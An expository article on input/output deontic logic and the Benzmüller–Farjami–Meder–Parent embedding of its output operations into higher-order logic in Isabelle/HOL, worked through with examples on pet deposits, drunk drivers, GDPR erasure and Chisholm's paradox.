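# Input/Output Logic in Higher-Order Logic: The Embedding by Benzmüller, Farjami, Meder and Parent

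## Norms as rules, and the tools for reasoning about them

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Input/output (I/O) logic is a family of deontic logics in which a set of norms turns facts (the input) into obligations (the output). David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced it in *Input/Output Logics* (2000). In *I/O Logic in HOL* (2019), Christoph Benzmüller, Ali Farjami, Paul Meder and Xavier Parent translated two members of the family into classical higher-order logic, for which theorem-proving software already existed. An earlier short note with the same title, by Benzmüller and Parent (2018), translated a simpler member, after a first attempt that turned out to be unsound.

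The translation was hard because theorem provers work on sentences that are true or false. A user supplies premises and a conjecture, and the software looks for a proof that the conjecture is true whenever the premises are. The norms of I/O logic are neither true nor false. People can obey or ignore "close the gate", but it makes no sense to call it true. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, name this as the main challenge. I/O logic has an "operational" semantics, a set of procedures for getting from inputs to outputs, whereas most logics define when a sentence is true.

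### Two families of deontic logic

The older family treats "it is obligatory that p" as a sentence, written Op, whose truth depends on a collection of possible worlds, or ways things might be. In Standard Deontic Logic, Op is true when p holds in all the ideal worlds. Dyadic deontic logics add a conditional operator O(p/q), "it ought to be that p, given q". One of them, Åqvist's System E, ranks worlds by how good they are. The approach is simple and elegant, and logicians can easily extend it with operators for knowledge, time or action.

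The second family, which includes I/O logic, evaluates obligations against an explicit list of norms. These systems determine which norms apply to given facts and what those norms require. Jörg Hansen coined the term "norm-based" for this family, which also includes John Horty's theory of reasons.

The case for the second family is partly philosophical. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) point out that philosophers widely accept a distinction between norms and declarative statements, but deontic logicians often ignore it. These logicians apply "and", "or" and "not" to norms, although the connectives operate on truth values. Dubislav and Jørgensen noticed this anomaly in the 1930s. Possible-worlds semantics, which spread from the 1960s, widened the gap between the philosophical view and logicians' practice because it has rules for computing the truth value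 of a norm.

There is also a practical argument. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) lists the known weaknesses of standard deontic logics: paradoxes, especially about obligations that arise when someone has broken another obligation, and little flexibility where norms depend on context or change over time. This argument is weaker than the philosophical one, because logicians developed dyadic deontic logics largely to deal with broken obligations, and basic I/O logic has its own difficulties with them. The philosophical argument doesn't depend on which logic handles them better.

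### From facts to obligations

Consider a landlord's house rules. A tenant who keeps a cat must pay a deposit. A tenant who keeps a dog must pay a deposit. If the tenant pays a deposit, the landlord must issue a receipt. I/O logic writes each rule as a pair (a, x), a conditional norm, which one reads "given a, it is obligatory that x". The first part is the body and the second the head:

(cat, deposit), (dog, deposit), (deposit, receipt)

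Both parts are formulas of propositional logic, which can contain "not", "and" and "or". The pair is not a formula, so one cannot negate it or join it to another pair with "or". If the tenant keeps a cat, that fact matches the body of the first norm, and one may detach the head and conclude that the deposit is obligatory.

Two pieces of notation make this exact. For a set of formulas A, Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from A in classical propositional logic. For a set of norms G, G(A) is the set of heads of those norms whose bodies belong to A. The simplest output operation, which Makinson and van der Torre call simple-minded output, is then

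out1(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

Reading from the inside out, one starts with the facts A and adds all their logical consequences, then applies the norms, and finally adds the logical consequences of the resulting heads. With "cat" as the only fact, applying the norms yields "deposit", and the last step adds weaker formulas such as "deposit or receipt". In their 2003 overview, Makinson and van der Torre describe logic in this role as a "secretarial assistant" that prepares the information going into the norms and unpacks what comes out, while the norms alone provide the step from fact to obligation.

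The definition also shows how a theorem prover could be used to reason about norms. Although the norm (cat, deposit) is neither true nor false, the claim that "deposit" belongs to out1(G, {cat}) is either true or false. A translation into higher-order logic has to capture claims of this form, which state what a set of norms yields.

Replacing a norm with a classical implication, such as "if cat, then deposit", would change which obligations follow. Classical logic returns its premises among its conclusions, so "cat" would come out as an obligation, though the rules do not oblige anyone to keep a cat. Classical logic would also let one infer "no cat" from "no deposit". Under out1 no such obligation follows, so a tenant who has not paid is not thereby obliged to give up the cat. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, adds a more serious case, with the norm that one ought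 not to kill and the fact that someone has killed. As an implication, the norm contradicts the fact, and everything follows from a contradiction. I/O logic returns only the obligation not to kill and its consequences.

### Reasoning by cases and recycling obligations

Simple-minded output, out1, has two gaps. First, suppose the landlord knows only that the tenant keeps a cat or a dog. A deposit is due either way, but "cat or dog" entails neither "cat" nor "dog", so no norm has a matching body and out1 yields nothing of interest. Second, out1 does not reuse its results as inputs. It yields "deposit" from "cat", but the third norm, which would then require a receipt, never applies.

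To close the first gap Makinson and van der Torre use complete sets. A set of formulas is maximal consistent if it is free of contradiction and any further formula would introduce one. Such a set settles every question, since for each formula it contains either the formula or its negation, and it therefore amounts to a full description of one possible situation. A complete set is either a maximal consistent set or L, the set of all formulas. L describes no possible situation; including it means that the definition still gives an answer when the input contradicts itself. Basic output is

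out2(G, A) = ⋂{Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete}

This operation applies the norms to each complete set V that contains the facts and keeps only what comes out every time. A complete set that contains "cat or dog" must contain "cat" or contain "dog", so "deposit" comes out in each case.

Basic reusable output closes both gaps by narrowing the choice of V:

out4(G, A) = ⋂{Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V ⊇ G(V), V complete}

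The extra condition that V contain G(V) restricts V to complete sets in which everything the norms require holds. If such a set contains "cat", it must also contain "deposit", and then the third norm yields "receipt". The remaining operation, simple-minded reusable output or out3, recycles outputs but does not reason by cases. Its definition uses all sets B that contain A, their own logical consequences and G(B), whether or not they are complete.

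Whether recycling is appropriate depends on the norms. Under out4, the landlord owes a receipt as soon as there is a cat in the flat, even if the tenant has paid nothing, and few landlords would read their rules that way. In *The Input/Output Logic Framework*, Hansen and van der Torre (2008) reproduce an example with the same structure from the 2000 paper. They defend recycling for cases where one wants to suppose that what is desirable has come about and ask what would be desirable next.

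### The rules

The same operations have a second description, in terms of rules that derive new pairs from old ones.

- SI, strengthening the input: from (a, x) infer (b, x), whenever b entails a. A norm about pets covers cats.
- WO, weakening the output: from (a, x) infer (a, y), whenever x entails y.
- AND, conjoining outputs: from (a, x) and (a, y) infer (a, x ∧ y).
- OR, disjoining inputs: two norms with the same head, (a, x) and (b, x), together yield (a ∨ b, x).
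- CT, cumulative transitivity: given (a, x), one may shorten (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y).

All four operations satisfy the first three rules. They differ in whether they satisfy OR, the rule for reasoning by cases, and CT, the rule for recycling. The last two columns show what each operation yields for the house rules, omitting weaker consequences and tautologies.

| Operation | SI, WO, AND | OR | CT | Given "cat" | Given "cat or dog" |
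|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| out1, simple-minded | yes | no | no | deposit | nothing |
| out2, basic | yes | yes | no | deposit | deposit |
| out3, simple-minded reusable | yes | no | yes | deposit, receipt | nothing |
| out4, basic reusable | yes | yes | yes | deposit, receipt | deposit, receipt |

The bottom right entry takes three steps. OR combines the first two norms into (cat ∨ dog, deposit). SI turns the third into ((cat ∨ dog) ∧ deposit, receipt). CT joins the two results into (cat ∨ dog, receipt).

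Makinson and van der Torre proved that a formula belongs to the output of an operation exactly when the corresponding rules derive it. *Intuitionistic Basis for Input/Output Logic* (Parent, Gabbay and van der Torre, 2013) restates the theorem, but also allows a derivation to start from the pair (⊤, ⊤), where ⊤ stands for a tautology. Without this pair, nothing could be derived from an empty set of norms, whereas Cn always yields at least the tautologies.

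Steen explains why having a computer derive directly from the rules works badly. Automatic provers usually search backwards from the goal, and these rules do not allow such a search. To reach (a, y) by CT, for instance, a prover has to guess the intermediate formula x, which appears nowhere in the goal. Benzmüller and his co-authors therefore started from the semantic side, and from a third description in the 2000 paper, which uses modal logic.

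### Boxes, worlds and higher-order logic

Modal logic adds an operator □, the box, to propositional logic. A model consists of a set of possible worlds and an accessibility relation between them, and □φ is true at a world when φ is true at every world accessible from it. The logic K places no condition on accessibility, and its characteristic axiom is □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). KT adds the axiom □φ → φ, which amounts to requiring that every world be accessible from itself. This axiom would be absurd if the box meant "it is obligatory that", since it would imply that nobody ever breaks a rule. In the translation, it only allows an output to serve as a fact for the next norm. K corresponds to out2 and KT to out4, and Steen notes that no such modal translation is available for out1 and out3. This explains the 2019 paper's choice of operations.

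Higher-order logic (HOL) is the target language. First-order logic can generalise over individuals, as in "every tenant", and HOL can also generalise over properties and functions. The version used here goes back to Alonzo Church and gives every expression a type, which prevents the paradoxes that arise from unrestricted use of properties. Individuals have type i, truth values have type o, and a property of individuals is a function from i to o. This expressive power makes HOL undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine the validity of every formula. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre reply that many practical problems fall into decidable fragments, which current provers pass on to specialised solvers, and that undecidability was seldom a problem in their case studies.

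A shallow semantical embedding defines the connectives of another logic directly as HOL terms that state their meaning. For modal logic, the individuals of type i play the part of worlds. A modal formula is true at some worlds and false at others, so it becomes a property of worlds, and the box becomes a term that spells out its truth condition. Take the claim that □(φ ∧ ψ) holds at every world. After translation it reads

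∀w ∀v (¬Rwv ∨ (φv ∧ ψv))

or in words: for any worlds w and v, either v is not accessible from w, or φ and ψ both hold at v. No box remains, and a prover that knows nothing of modal logic can work on the formula.

The alternative is a deep embedding, which represents the formulas of the other logic as a data structure and evaluates them piece by piece. Proofs about a deep embedding typically need induction, which hinders automation. Shallow embeddings avoid this difficulty but leave open whether the HOL definitions match the original logic. An embedding is faithful if a statement holds in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. The 2019 paper proves this for both of its operations. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) linked deep and shallow embeddings of a modal logic inside HOL so that software can find the proof of faithfulness automatically.

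The 2019 paper uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that lets users write definitions and theorems and checks every step of a proof. It relies mainly on two of Isabelle/HOL's tools, Sledgehammer and Nitpick. Sledgehammer sends a conjecture to a range of automatic provers and reports any proof they find. Nitpick looks for small finite models. A model in which the premises hold and the conjecture fails shows that the conjecture does not follow, and a model that satisfies a set of assumptions shows that they are consistent. A failed search by either tool is inconclusive, because a proof may be too long to find and a countermodel too large.

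The embedding is part of a larger project, LogiKEy, whose stated motivation is "the control and governance of intelligent autonomous systems". Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre picture an ethical reasoner that checks an AI planner's proposed actions against explicit legal and moral rules before the system carries them out. They divide its development into three layers. The first contains logics and combinations of logics, and I/O logic is a candidate for it. The second contains theories of a legal or ethical domain, such as data protection law, which engineers write in one of those logics. The third contains applications and test cases. If engineers find problems at a higher layer, they can go back and change a lower one, or even replace the logic itself. They can keep using the same provers because every layer is written in HOL.

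## How the output operations are translated into higher-order logic

One small case makes a good test of any translation, because out1 and out2 disagree about it:

G = {(a, e), (b, e)}, with the input a ∨ b

This is the tenant with a cat or a dog again, and e is the deposit: out1 must not yield e, and out2 must.

### Entailment as plain implication

In their 2018 note, Benzmüller and Parent began with out1. They represented every formula of I/O logic as a HOL term of type o, meaning a truth value, and every norm as a pair of such terms. The definition of out1 adds to the facts everything they entail, so they also needed a HOL counterpart for "a entails s". The deduction theorem of propositional logic, which says that a entails s exactly when the implication a → s is valid, seemed to supply one. They wrote entailment as a → s and left out "is valid".

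They then defined a function, outpre, for the heads that the input triggers. A formula y belongs to outpre(G, a) if there is some f such that a → f holds and the pair (f, y) is in G. For the input a this gives the right answer, since f can be a itself. For the input a ∨ b, the claim that e is a triggered head unfolds into

∃f (((a ∨ b) → f) ∧ ((f, e) = (a, e) ∨ (f, e) = (b, e)))

The part after the conjunction sign forces f to be a or b, so the formula simplifies to

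((a ∨ b) → a) ∨ ((a ∨ b) → b)

This is valid in classical logic, by the law of excluded middle applied to a ∨ b. If a ∨ b is false, both implications hold, because an implication with a false antecedent is true. If it is true, then a or b is true, and the matching implication holds. The prover therefore derives e, which out1 does not yield, so the embedding is unsound.

The deduction theorem supports a different claim, namely that (a ∨ b) → a is valid or (a ∨ b) → b is valid. Neither is valid, since a ∨ b can be true while a is false or while b is false. Omitting "is valid" is harmless when the implication is the whole conjecture, because the prover checks the conjecture for validity anyway, but not when the implication is part of a larger formula, as in outpre.

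In a footnote, Benzmüller and Parent describe the same error another way. Type o contains only two objects, true and false, so formulas with the same truth value are identical in HOL. In any one model, a ∨ b has the same truth value as at least one of a and b. (a ∨ b, e) is then identical to one of the two norms, and the input matches a body it should not.

### Formulas as sets of worlds

For the repair they borrowed possible worlds from the HOL embeddings of modal logic, though out1 involves no box. Formulas of I/O logic now become properties of worlds, as modal formulas do, and one can picture each as the set of worlds where it is true. The connectives work world by world. A separate definition turns a property of worlds back into a truth value:

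valid φ := ∀w (φ w)

In the new version of outpre, a → f must be valid in this sense, meaning that it holds at every world. Since "valid" is now part of the HOL term, the term can safely appear inside a larger formula.

With the input a ∨ b, the formula f must be true wherever a ∨ b is true, and it must also be identical to a or to b. Nitpick quickly finds a model with two worlds, i1 and i2, in which no f meets both conditions. In this model, a is true only at i2 and b only at i1, while a ∨ b is true at both, so no norm applies and e is not in the output. A countermodel needs at least two worlds, because with only one, each formula would again have just one truth value and the argument from excluded middle would be valid.

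The repaired embedding gives the right answers for the inputs a and a ∨ b, but it only approximates out1. Benzmüller and Parent count x as output if three triggered heads, not necessarily different ones, jointly imply it. If the input triggers four norms with unrelated heads p, q, r and s, out1 yields p ∧ q ∧ r ∧ s, but the embedding does not. They adopted the limit for convenience and put off a proper definition. HOL can express the exact condition, which is that x is true at every world where all the triggered heads are true. *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL* (Farjami and Pasetto, 2026) uses a definition of this kind in an algebraic embedding. The 2018 definition also assumes that the input triggers at least one norm, but adding a clause that admits every valid x removes that assumption.

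More seriously, Benzmüller and Parent left the proof that the embedding is faithful to future work. Their first attempt had also looked reasonable and relied on a standard theorem, so correct answers to a couple of queries are weak evidence of faithfulness. They were also trying to embed the derivation rules of out1. That approach avoids the limit of three heads, but proof search and countermodel search seemed less effective in their experiments.

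### Boxing the heads of norms

In 2019, Benzmüller and colleagues embedded out2 and out4 in HOL indirectly, by combining Makinson and van der Torre's modal description of the two operations with existing HOL embeddings of K and KT.

Each norm (b, y) becomes the modal formula b → □y, and G□ is the set of all the norms in G after this change. The input stays as it is. A formula x then belongs to out2(G, A) exactly when it meets two conditions:

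- the box condition: G□ and A together prove □x in K;
- the heads condition: x follows in propositional logic from the heads of all the norms in G, that is, x ∈ Cn(G(L)), where L is the set of all formulas.

For out4, KT replaces K in the box condition.

Unlike the norm it translates, b → □y is true or false at each world. This is compatible with the view that norms lack truth values, because the theorem is only that the two formalisms agree on outputs. The box also prevents the unwanted results of plain implication. Given a → □e, the fact a does not yield □a, and the fact ¬e does not yield □¬a.

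The characterisation works because its two conditions together cover every complete set that contains the input, as the definition of out2 requires. The propositional formulas true at a possible world form a maximal consistent set V. If the translated norms hold at that world, every head in G(V) must be true at all accessible worlds, and nothing else is required of those worlds. The premises therefore guarantee □x at such a world exactly when x follows from G(V). The box condition requires □x wherever the input is true, so it covers every maximal consistent set that contains the input. The only other complete set is L. It contains the body of every norm, so it yields the consequences of all the heads, and the heads condition covers this case.

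In the running example, the box condition requires □e to follow from a → □e, b → □e and a ∨ b. It does, because at any world where a ∨ b is true, a or b is true, and either one implies □e. The same case distinction made the first embedding of out1 incorrect, but it is correct here because out2 is meant to allow reasoning by cases.

The heads condition is redundant for most inputs, but out2 can need it when the input is contradictory. For example, let G = {(a, e)} and let the input be {a, ¬a}. A contradiction proves everything, so the premises prove □p for every p, and the box condition alone would make everything obligatory. By the definition of out2, however, the output is only Cn(e), because L is the only complete set that contains both a and ¬a, and the only head it triggers is e. The heads condition produces the same result by excluding every p that does not follow from e.

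When the input is consistent, some maximal consistent set contains it. Any x that satisfies the box condition then follows from the heads triggered by that set, and therefore from all the heads. So for out2, the heads condition excludes nothing more. For out4, the heads condition can still matter when the facts violate a norm, because KT may then make the premises contradictory.

Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023), in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*, showed that the heads condition also accounts for the difference between the four original I/O logics and four "causal" versions due to Alexander Bochman, in which (a, x) means that a causes x. The causal versions add the pair (⊥, ⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction. Weakening the output then gives (⊥, x) for every x, so a contradictory input outputs everything. They proved that a pair is derivable in an original logic exactly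 when it is derivable in the causal counterpart and its head follows from the heads of the given norms. Their later modal translation, which boxes the bodies of norms instead of the heads, does not need the heads condition and also covers out1 and out3.

Makinson and van der Torre's theorem allows some choice of modal logic. For out2, any system between K0, a weakened form of K, and K45 gives the same outputs. K45 adds two axioms about nested modal operators, but these make no difference here because the translated norms contain no nested operators. Benzmüller and colleagues chose K and KT because Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson had already embedded them.

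### The HOL terms

The embedding of K uses a constant r for the accessibility relation, so that r X Y means that world Y is accessible from world X. The notation λX t stands for the function that takes X to t. The connectives of K and the notion of validity are then abbreviations for the following terms:

¬ := λA λX ¬(A X)

∨ := λA λB λX (A X ∨ B X)

□ := λA λX ∀Y (¬(r X Y) ∨ A Y)

vld := λA ∀S (A S)

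The symbols to the left of := belong to the modal logic, and those to the right are HOL's own. A and B are modal formulas, while X, Y and S are worlds. A world has the property ¬A when it lacks A, and the term for □ is the box's usual truth condition. The term vld does the same work as "valid" in the 2018 note. Conjunction and implication are the usual abbreviations in terms of ¬ and ∨. For KT one adds a premise, REF, which makes every world accessible from itself:

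REF := ∀X (r X X)

With implications written out for readability, the box condition for the running example becomes

∀w (((a w → ∀v (r w v → e v)) ∧ (b w → ∀v (r w v → e v)) ∧ (a w ∨ b w)) → ∀v (r w v → e v))

The formula quantifies only over worlds, so a first-order prover can handle it, even though the definitions it is built from are higher-order.

### Why the embedding is faithful

Benzmüller and colleagues use a chain of equivalent statements to prove that the embedding of out2 is faithful. Below, ⋀ joins all the members of a set with "and", and ⌊φ⌋ is the HOL translation of the modal formula φ.

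1. x ∈ out2(G, A).
2. G□ ∪ A proves □x in K, and x ∈ Cn(G(L)).
3. The formulas ⋀(G□ ∪ A) → □x and ⋀G(L) → x are true at every world of every possible-worlds model.
4. The terms vld ⌊⋀(G□ ∪ A) → □x⌋ and vld ⌊⋀G(L) → x⌋ are valid in HOL.

Line 2 follows from line 1 by Makinson and van der Torre's theorem. Line 3 follows from line 2 by the soundness and completeness of K, which together mean that a formula is provable in K exactly when it holds in all models. The heads condition contains no box, so this step needs only the fact that a propositional formula is valid in K exactly when it is a tautology.

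The step to line 4 uses Benzmüller and Paulson's earlier theorem that the embedding of K is faithful. Its proof converts possible-worlds models into HOL models and back. The worlds become the individuals of type i, the accessibility relation becomes r, and the set of worlds where a letter is true becomes the property that the letter denotes. The reverse conversion uses the same correspondence. A modal formula is true at a world exactly when its translation is true of the corresponding individual, so a countermodel on either side gives a countermodel on the other, and the two notions of validity coincide. The chain for out4 is the same, with KT in place of K and REF as an additional premise in HOL.

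The theorems hold only for finite G and A, because lines 3 and 4 join all the translated norms and facts into one formula, and a formula cannot be infinitely long. This matters little in practice, since any written code of rules is finite. A second restriction matters more to logicians. No HOL term stands for out2 itself, so one has to write out the boxed norms, the facts and the heads for the particular G in each query. In the 2018 note, by contrast, out1 is a HOL function that takes G as an argument, so one can at least formulate a claim about every set of norms inside HOL. The 2019 translation lacks that generality, but its outputs are exact and it comes with a proof of faithfulness.

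### Testing the rules OR and CT

Benzmüller and colleagues implemented both embeddings in Isabelle/HOL and tried them on two small sets of norms. The published file for out2 also contains the larger example, about two drunk drivers. The file is part of the dataset that *LogiKEy workbench* (Benzmüller, Farjami and colleagues, 2020) describes.

The running example tests OR, the rule for reasoning by cases. Sledgehammer proved both conditions for out2, so e is an output, as it should be. The heads condition is trivial here because both norms have e as their head. In an earlier draft of the paper, Benzmüller and colleagues declared each letter twice, once as a property of worlds for the box condition and once as a plain truth value for the heads condition. Plain truth values are safe in the heads condition because the implication is the whole conjecture. The published version uses vld for both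 conditions, so it declares each letter only once.

In Isabelle, a, b and e are specified only by their type, so the proof holds for any formulas of that type. However, it covers only one pattern of two norms. In *Input/output logic*, Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015) prove on paper that OR holds for out2 for any set of norms.

The other test concerns CT, the rule for recycling outputs, with

G = {(a, b), (a ∧ b, e)} and the input a

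In terms of the house rules, a tenant with a cat must pay a deposit, and if a tenant has a cat and has paid, the landlord must issue a receipt. CT would derive (a, e), a receipt as soon as there is a cat. Since out2 does not satisfy CT, e should not come out, and Nitpick confirmed this with a countermodel to the box condition. It has two worlds:

| World | True letters | Accessible worlds |
|---|---|---|
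| i1 | b | i1 |
| i2 | a | i1 |

In the countermodel, the input a is true at i2. The only world accessible from i2 is i1, where b is true, so □b is true at i2 and the translated norm a → □b holds. Since b is false at i2, a ∧ b is false there and (a ∧ b) → □e also holds. All the premises are thus true at i2. But e is false at i1, so □e is false at i2 and does not follow from the premises. In the tenant example, there is a cat in the flat at i2 and the deposit is unpaid. Paying the deposit is obligatory there, but the norm about the receipt is not triggered.

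The earlier draft points out that the countermodel depends on i2 not being accessible from itself. For out4, Benzmüller and colleagues declared the accessibility relation reflexive, and Sledgehammer then proved the box condition. In the proof, a and the first norm give □b. Since every world is now accessible from itself, b is true at the starting world. Then a ∧ b is also true there, and the second norm gives □e.

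## What the embedding does when norms are violated

The two drunk drivers in Benzmüller and colleagues' Isabelle file come from the philosophical debate about moral luck, or whether luck can make a moral difference. Paul and Ali drink the same amount at the same bar and drive home drunk. Ali meets nobody and arrives safely. A child suddenly appears in front of Paul's car, and because alcohol has slowed his reactions, he hits and kills the child. Most people would judge Paul more harshly, although neither man meant any harm.

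### Two drunk drivers

Benzmüller and colleagues give Paul three norms:

- (⊤, ¬kill ∧ ¬hurt): he must neither kill nor hurt the child.
- (⊤, careful): he must drive carefully.
- (¬careful, stay): if he does not drive carefully, he must stay where he is.

The body ⊤ makes the first two norms unconditional. Paul's input consists of five facts: he is drunk; he drives; the child jumps in front of the car; if he is drunk, he does not drive carefully; and if he does not drive carefully and the child jumps, he kills or hurts the child. Ali has the same norms and facts, with his name in place of Paul's, except that his input leaves out the child's jump.

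Nitpick found a model of Paul's norms and facts, so the formalisation is consistent. Sledgehammer then proved that Paul ought to stay where he is: he is drunk, so he does not drive carefully, and the third norm applies. To detect violations, Benzmüller and colleagues look for a formula α that is obligatory although the facts imply its negation:

α ∈ out2(G, A) and ¬α ∈ Cn(A)

By this test, Paul violated both the norm on careful driving and the norm on harming the child. Ali also drove carelessly, but Nitpick found a countermodel to the claim that he violated the norm on harm, because the facts about him don't imply that he hit anyone.

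The two men therefore differ by one violation, which depends on one fact that neither of them controlled. This shows where luck enters the case, but not whether it should count. Paul has the extra violation because the modeller included a norm about outcomes. With norms about conduct only, the two men would have the same number of violations. Someone who rejects moral luck could accept every proof in the file and still hold that Paul is no more to blame than Ali, because the embedding deals only with obligations and violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* entry separates judgments that an action is right or wrong from judgments of responsibility and blame, and much of the literature is about the latter.

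The embedding also does not represent an agent's control. The 2019 paper treats "Paul drives carefully" as an ordinary proposition. Meder (2018) had already tried moral-luck examples in the master's thesis *Deontic Agency and Moral Luck*, using an I/O logic with operators for time and for an agent's "seeing to it" that something happens.

The modeller is also responsible for several smaller gaps. The paper describes both men as having broken the rule against driving while intoxicated, but the three norms include no such rule. The child dies in the story, but the facts imply only that Paul killed or hurt the child, so the prover cannot conclude that he killed anyone. The facts also omit the truism that someone who stays put does not drive. With it, the prover could also show that both men violated the third norm.

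### Unlawful data processing

An earlier draft of the paper took its application from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead. Benzmüller and colleagues used these norms:

- (⊤, lawful): a company must process personal data lawfully.
- (¬lawful, erase): if it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
- (lawful, ¬erase): if it has processed the data lawfully, it must keep them.

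The first two norms paraphrase articles 5 and 17 of the regulation. The third represents something like an agreement between the company and a customer. With "¬lawful" as the input, Isabelle's automatic provers established both conditions for "erase", so the company must erase the data.

Benzmüller and colleagues also checked that the norms do not yield the absurd obligation "kill boss". Nitpick found a countermodel with two worlds. Processing is unlawful at i2. The only world accessible from i2 is i1, where processing is lawful, the company erases the data and nobody kills the boss. All the premises hold at i2, but □(kill boss) does not.

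The heads include both "erase" and "¬erase", and everything follows from a contradiction, so the formula satisfies the heads condition even though no norm mentions the boss. Only the box condition excludes this absurd obligation, and the countermodel works only because i2 is not accessible from itself.

### Chisholm's case

The data-protection norms have the same form as a well-known puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to help his neighbours. If he helps them, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not help them, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not help them. In I/O notation:

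G = {(⊤, h), (h, t), (¬h, ¬t)}, with the input ¬h

Lawful processing corresponds to h, and keeping the data corresponds to t. The obligation not to tell is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning it applies because Jones has violated another obligation. The calculation below uses the two-condition translation and is not a reported Isabelle run.

For out2, take any world where the premises hold. The first norm gives □h. Since h is false there, the third norm gives □¬t and the second gives nothing. The heads h, t and ¬t contradict each other, so the heads condition excludes nothing, and the result is

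out2(G, {¬h}) = Cn({h, ¬t})

This output is consistent and correctly includes the obligation not to announce a visit. It also includes the obligation to help, which the facts rule out. To meet both obligations, Jones would have to help without announcing his visit, which the second norm forbids.

Whether h belongs in the output depends on what one wants to know. An auditor needs it, because the test for violations works only if the output still contains the violated obligation. Someone who has missed the chance to help and wants to know what to do now has little use for h.

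The result is much worse for out4, which makes everything obligatory. The KT axiom □h → h yields h from □h, and h contradicts the input. The premises therefore entail □x for every x, and the contradictory heads entail every x as well. Steen notes that out3 also gives an inconsistent output here. In the GDPR example, using out4 instead of out2 would oblige the company to kill the boss.

Even when the heads are consistent with each other, out4 goes wrong. Let G = {(⊤, h), (p, q)}, again with the input ¬h. The premises are contradictory in KT, so only the heads condition restricts the output, and q passes it. One violated unconditional norm has triggered the head of an unrelated norm whose body, p, is not among the facts. The derivation rules give the same result:

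1. SI turns (⊤, h) into (¬h, h).
2. SI turns (p, q) into (¬h ∧ h, q), because a contradiction entails p.
3. CT combines the two into (¬h, q).

Suppose the code for drunk drivers also required anyone who had hit a child to call an ambulance. Under out4, Ali would have to call one, because he broke the norm on careful driving. This is a fault in out4 itself, so a faithful embedding has to reproduce it.

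### Dropping norms until the output fits the facts

System E handles violations by ranking worlds. Makinson and van der Torre's remedy for I/O logic, in *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), is to drop norms. Constrained I/O logic takes a further set of formulas C, the constraints, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Find the maximal subsets G′ of G for which out(G′, A) is consistent with C. Restoring any dropped norm to such a subset would destroy consistency. These subsets form the maxfamily.
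2. Compute the output of each subset. These outputs form the outfamily.
3. Combine them. Sceptical output keeps the formulas that all the outputs share, and credulous output keeps those that appear in at least one.

For contrary-to-duty cases, the constraints are usually the facts, so C = A. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) attributes this choice to Bengt Hansson's view that the input is "settled". What has happened cannot be undone, and if "ought" implies "can", no obligation should require undoing it.

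In Chisholm's case, any subset that contains (⊤, h) outputs h and so conflicts with the fact ¬h. Dropping that norm leaves {(h, t), (¬h, ¬t)}, which outputs only ¬t and its consequences. Since this is the only maximal subset, sceptical and credulous output agree, as Steen calculates for out3 and out4. By the same reasoning, the company in the GDPR example must erase the data, and no obligation to kill the boss follows.

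The drawback is that violated obligations disappear from the output. When C = A, nothing in the output can contradict the facts, so the 2019 test for violations can never succeed. Paul would still have to stay where he is, but the output would no longer include his obligation to drive carefully. A program that both advises people and detects their violations would also need to compute unconstrained output.

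In their 2003 overview, Makinson and van der Torre raise further doubts, including that the result depends on how a code words its norms. In an example they adapt from Prakken and Sergot, one norm bans both fences and dogs at a cottage, and a second requires the owner of any dog kept there to put up a fence and a warning sign. When there is a dog, constrained out1 drops the first norm and requires the fence and the sign. If the code instead splits the first norm into "no fence" and "no dog", constrained out1 still drops "no dog", but "no fence" survives in one maximal subset and the norm requiring a fence and a sign survives in another. Credulous output then contains both "fence" and "no fence", while sceptical output requires only that there be a sign if there is a fence.

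Makinson and van der Torre also ask whether the method removes too much, since it keeps or drops each norm whole. In Paul's case, the facts imply that he has killed or hurt the child, so constrained output drops the entire first norm, including the ban on killing, even if the child is lying injured in the road. The ban survives if the modeller splits the norm in two and adds the fact that killing someone involves hurting them. They consider splitting all such norms automatically, but remark that this looks "suspiciously like hacking".

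### Constrained output in higher-order logic

The 2019 translation does not extend easily to constrained output. Defining a maximal subset requires comparing the outputs of different sets of norms, but the translation has no HOL term for out2 that takes a set of norms as its argument. Steen adds that no modal translation like the one for out2 and out4 is available for the constrained versions. Farjami and Pasetto therefore used an algebraic approach that covers all four output operations and their constrained versions.

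Farjami and Pasetto again represent a formula as a set of points, and φ ≤ ψ means that φ entails ψ. A base operator ◇ takes a formula φ to the conjunction of the heads of all norms whose body is φ. On its own, this operator applies a norm only when φ is exactly its body, so a norm about pets does not yet apply to cats. For each output operation, they consider operators f with f(φ) ≤ ◇φ for every φ, so every explicit norm takes effect. They then impose some of the following conditions.

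| Condition | Definition | Rule it yields | Imposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | if φ ≤ ψ, then f(φ) ≤ f(ψ) | SI | all four |
| Regular | monotone, and f(φ ∨ ψ) = f(φ) ∨ f(ψ) | OR | out2, out4 |
| Cumulative | f(φ) ≤ f(φ ∧ f(φ)) | CT | out3, out4 |

The output operation is the largest operator that meets the conditions. A formula x is output for the input φ when f(φ) ≤ x, so a larger f(φ) entails fewer formulas. The largest operator therefore gives only the obligations that follow from the norms and rules.

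The case for the embedding's faithfulness depends on an earlier theorem in algebra that characterises the four operations in this way. In Isabelle, Farjami and Pasetto use an axiom to postulate each largest operator and prove the derivation rules as general lemmas, whereas the 2019 tests covered only particular sets of norms. Nitpick confirmed that OR is not derivable for out3.

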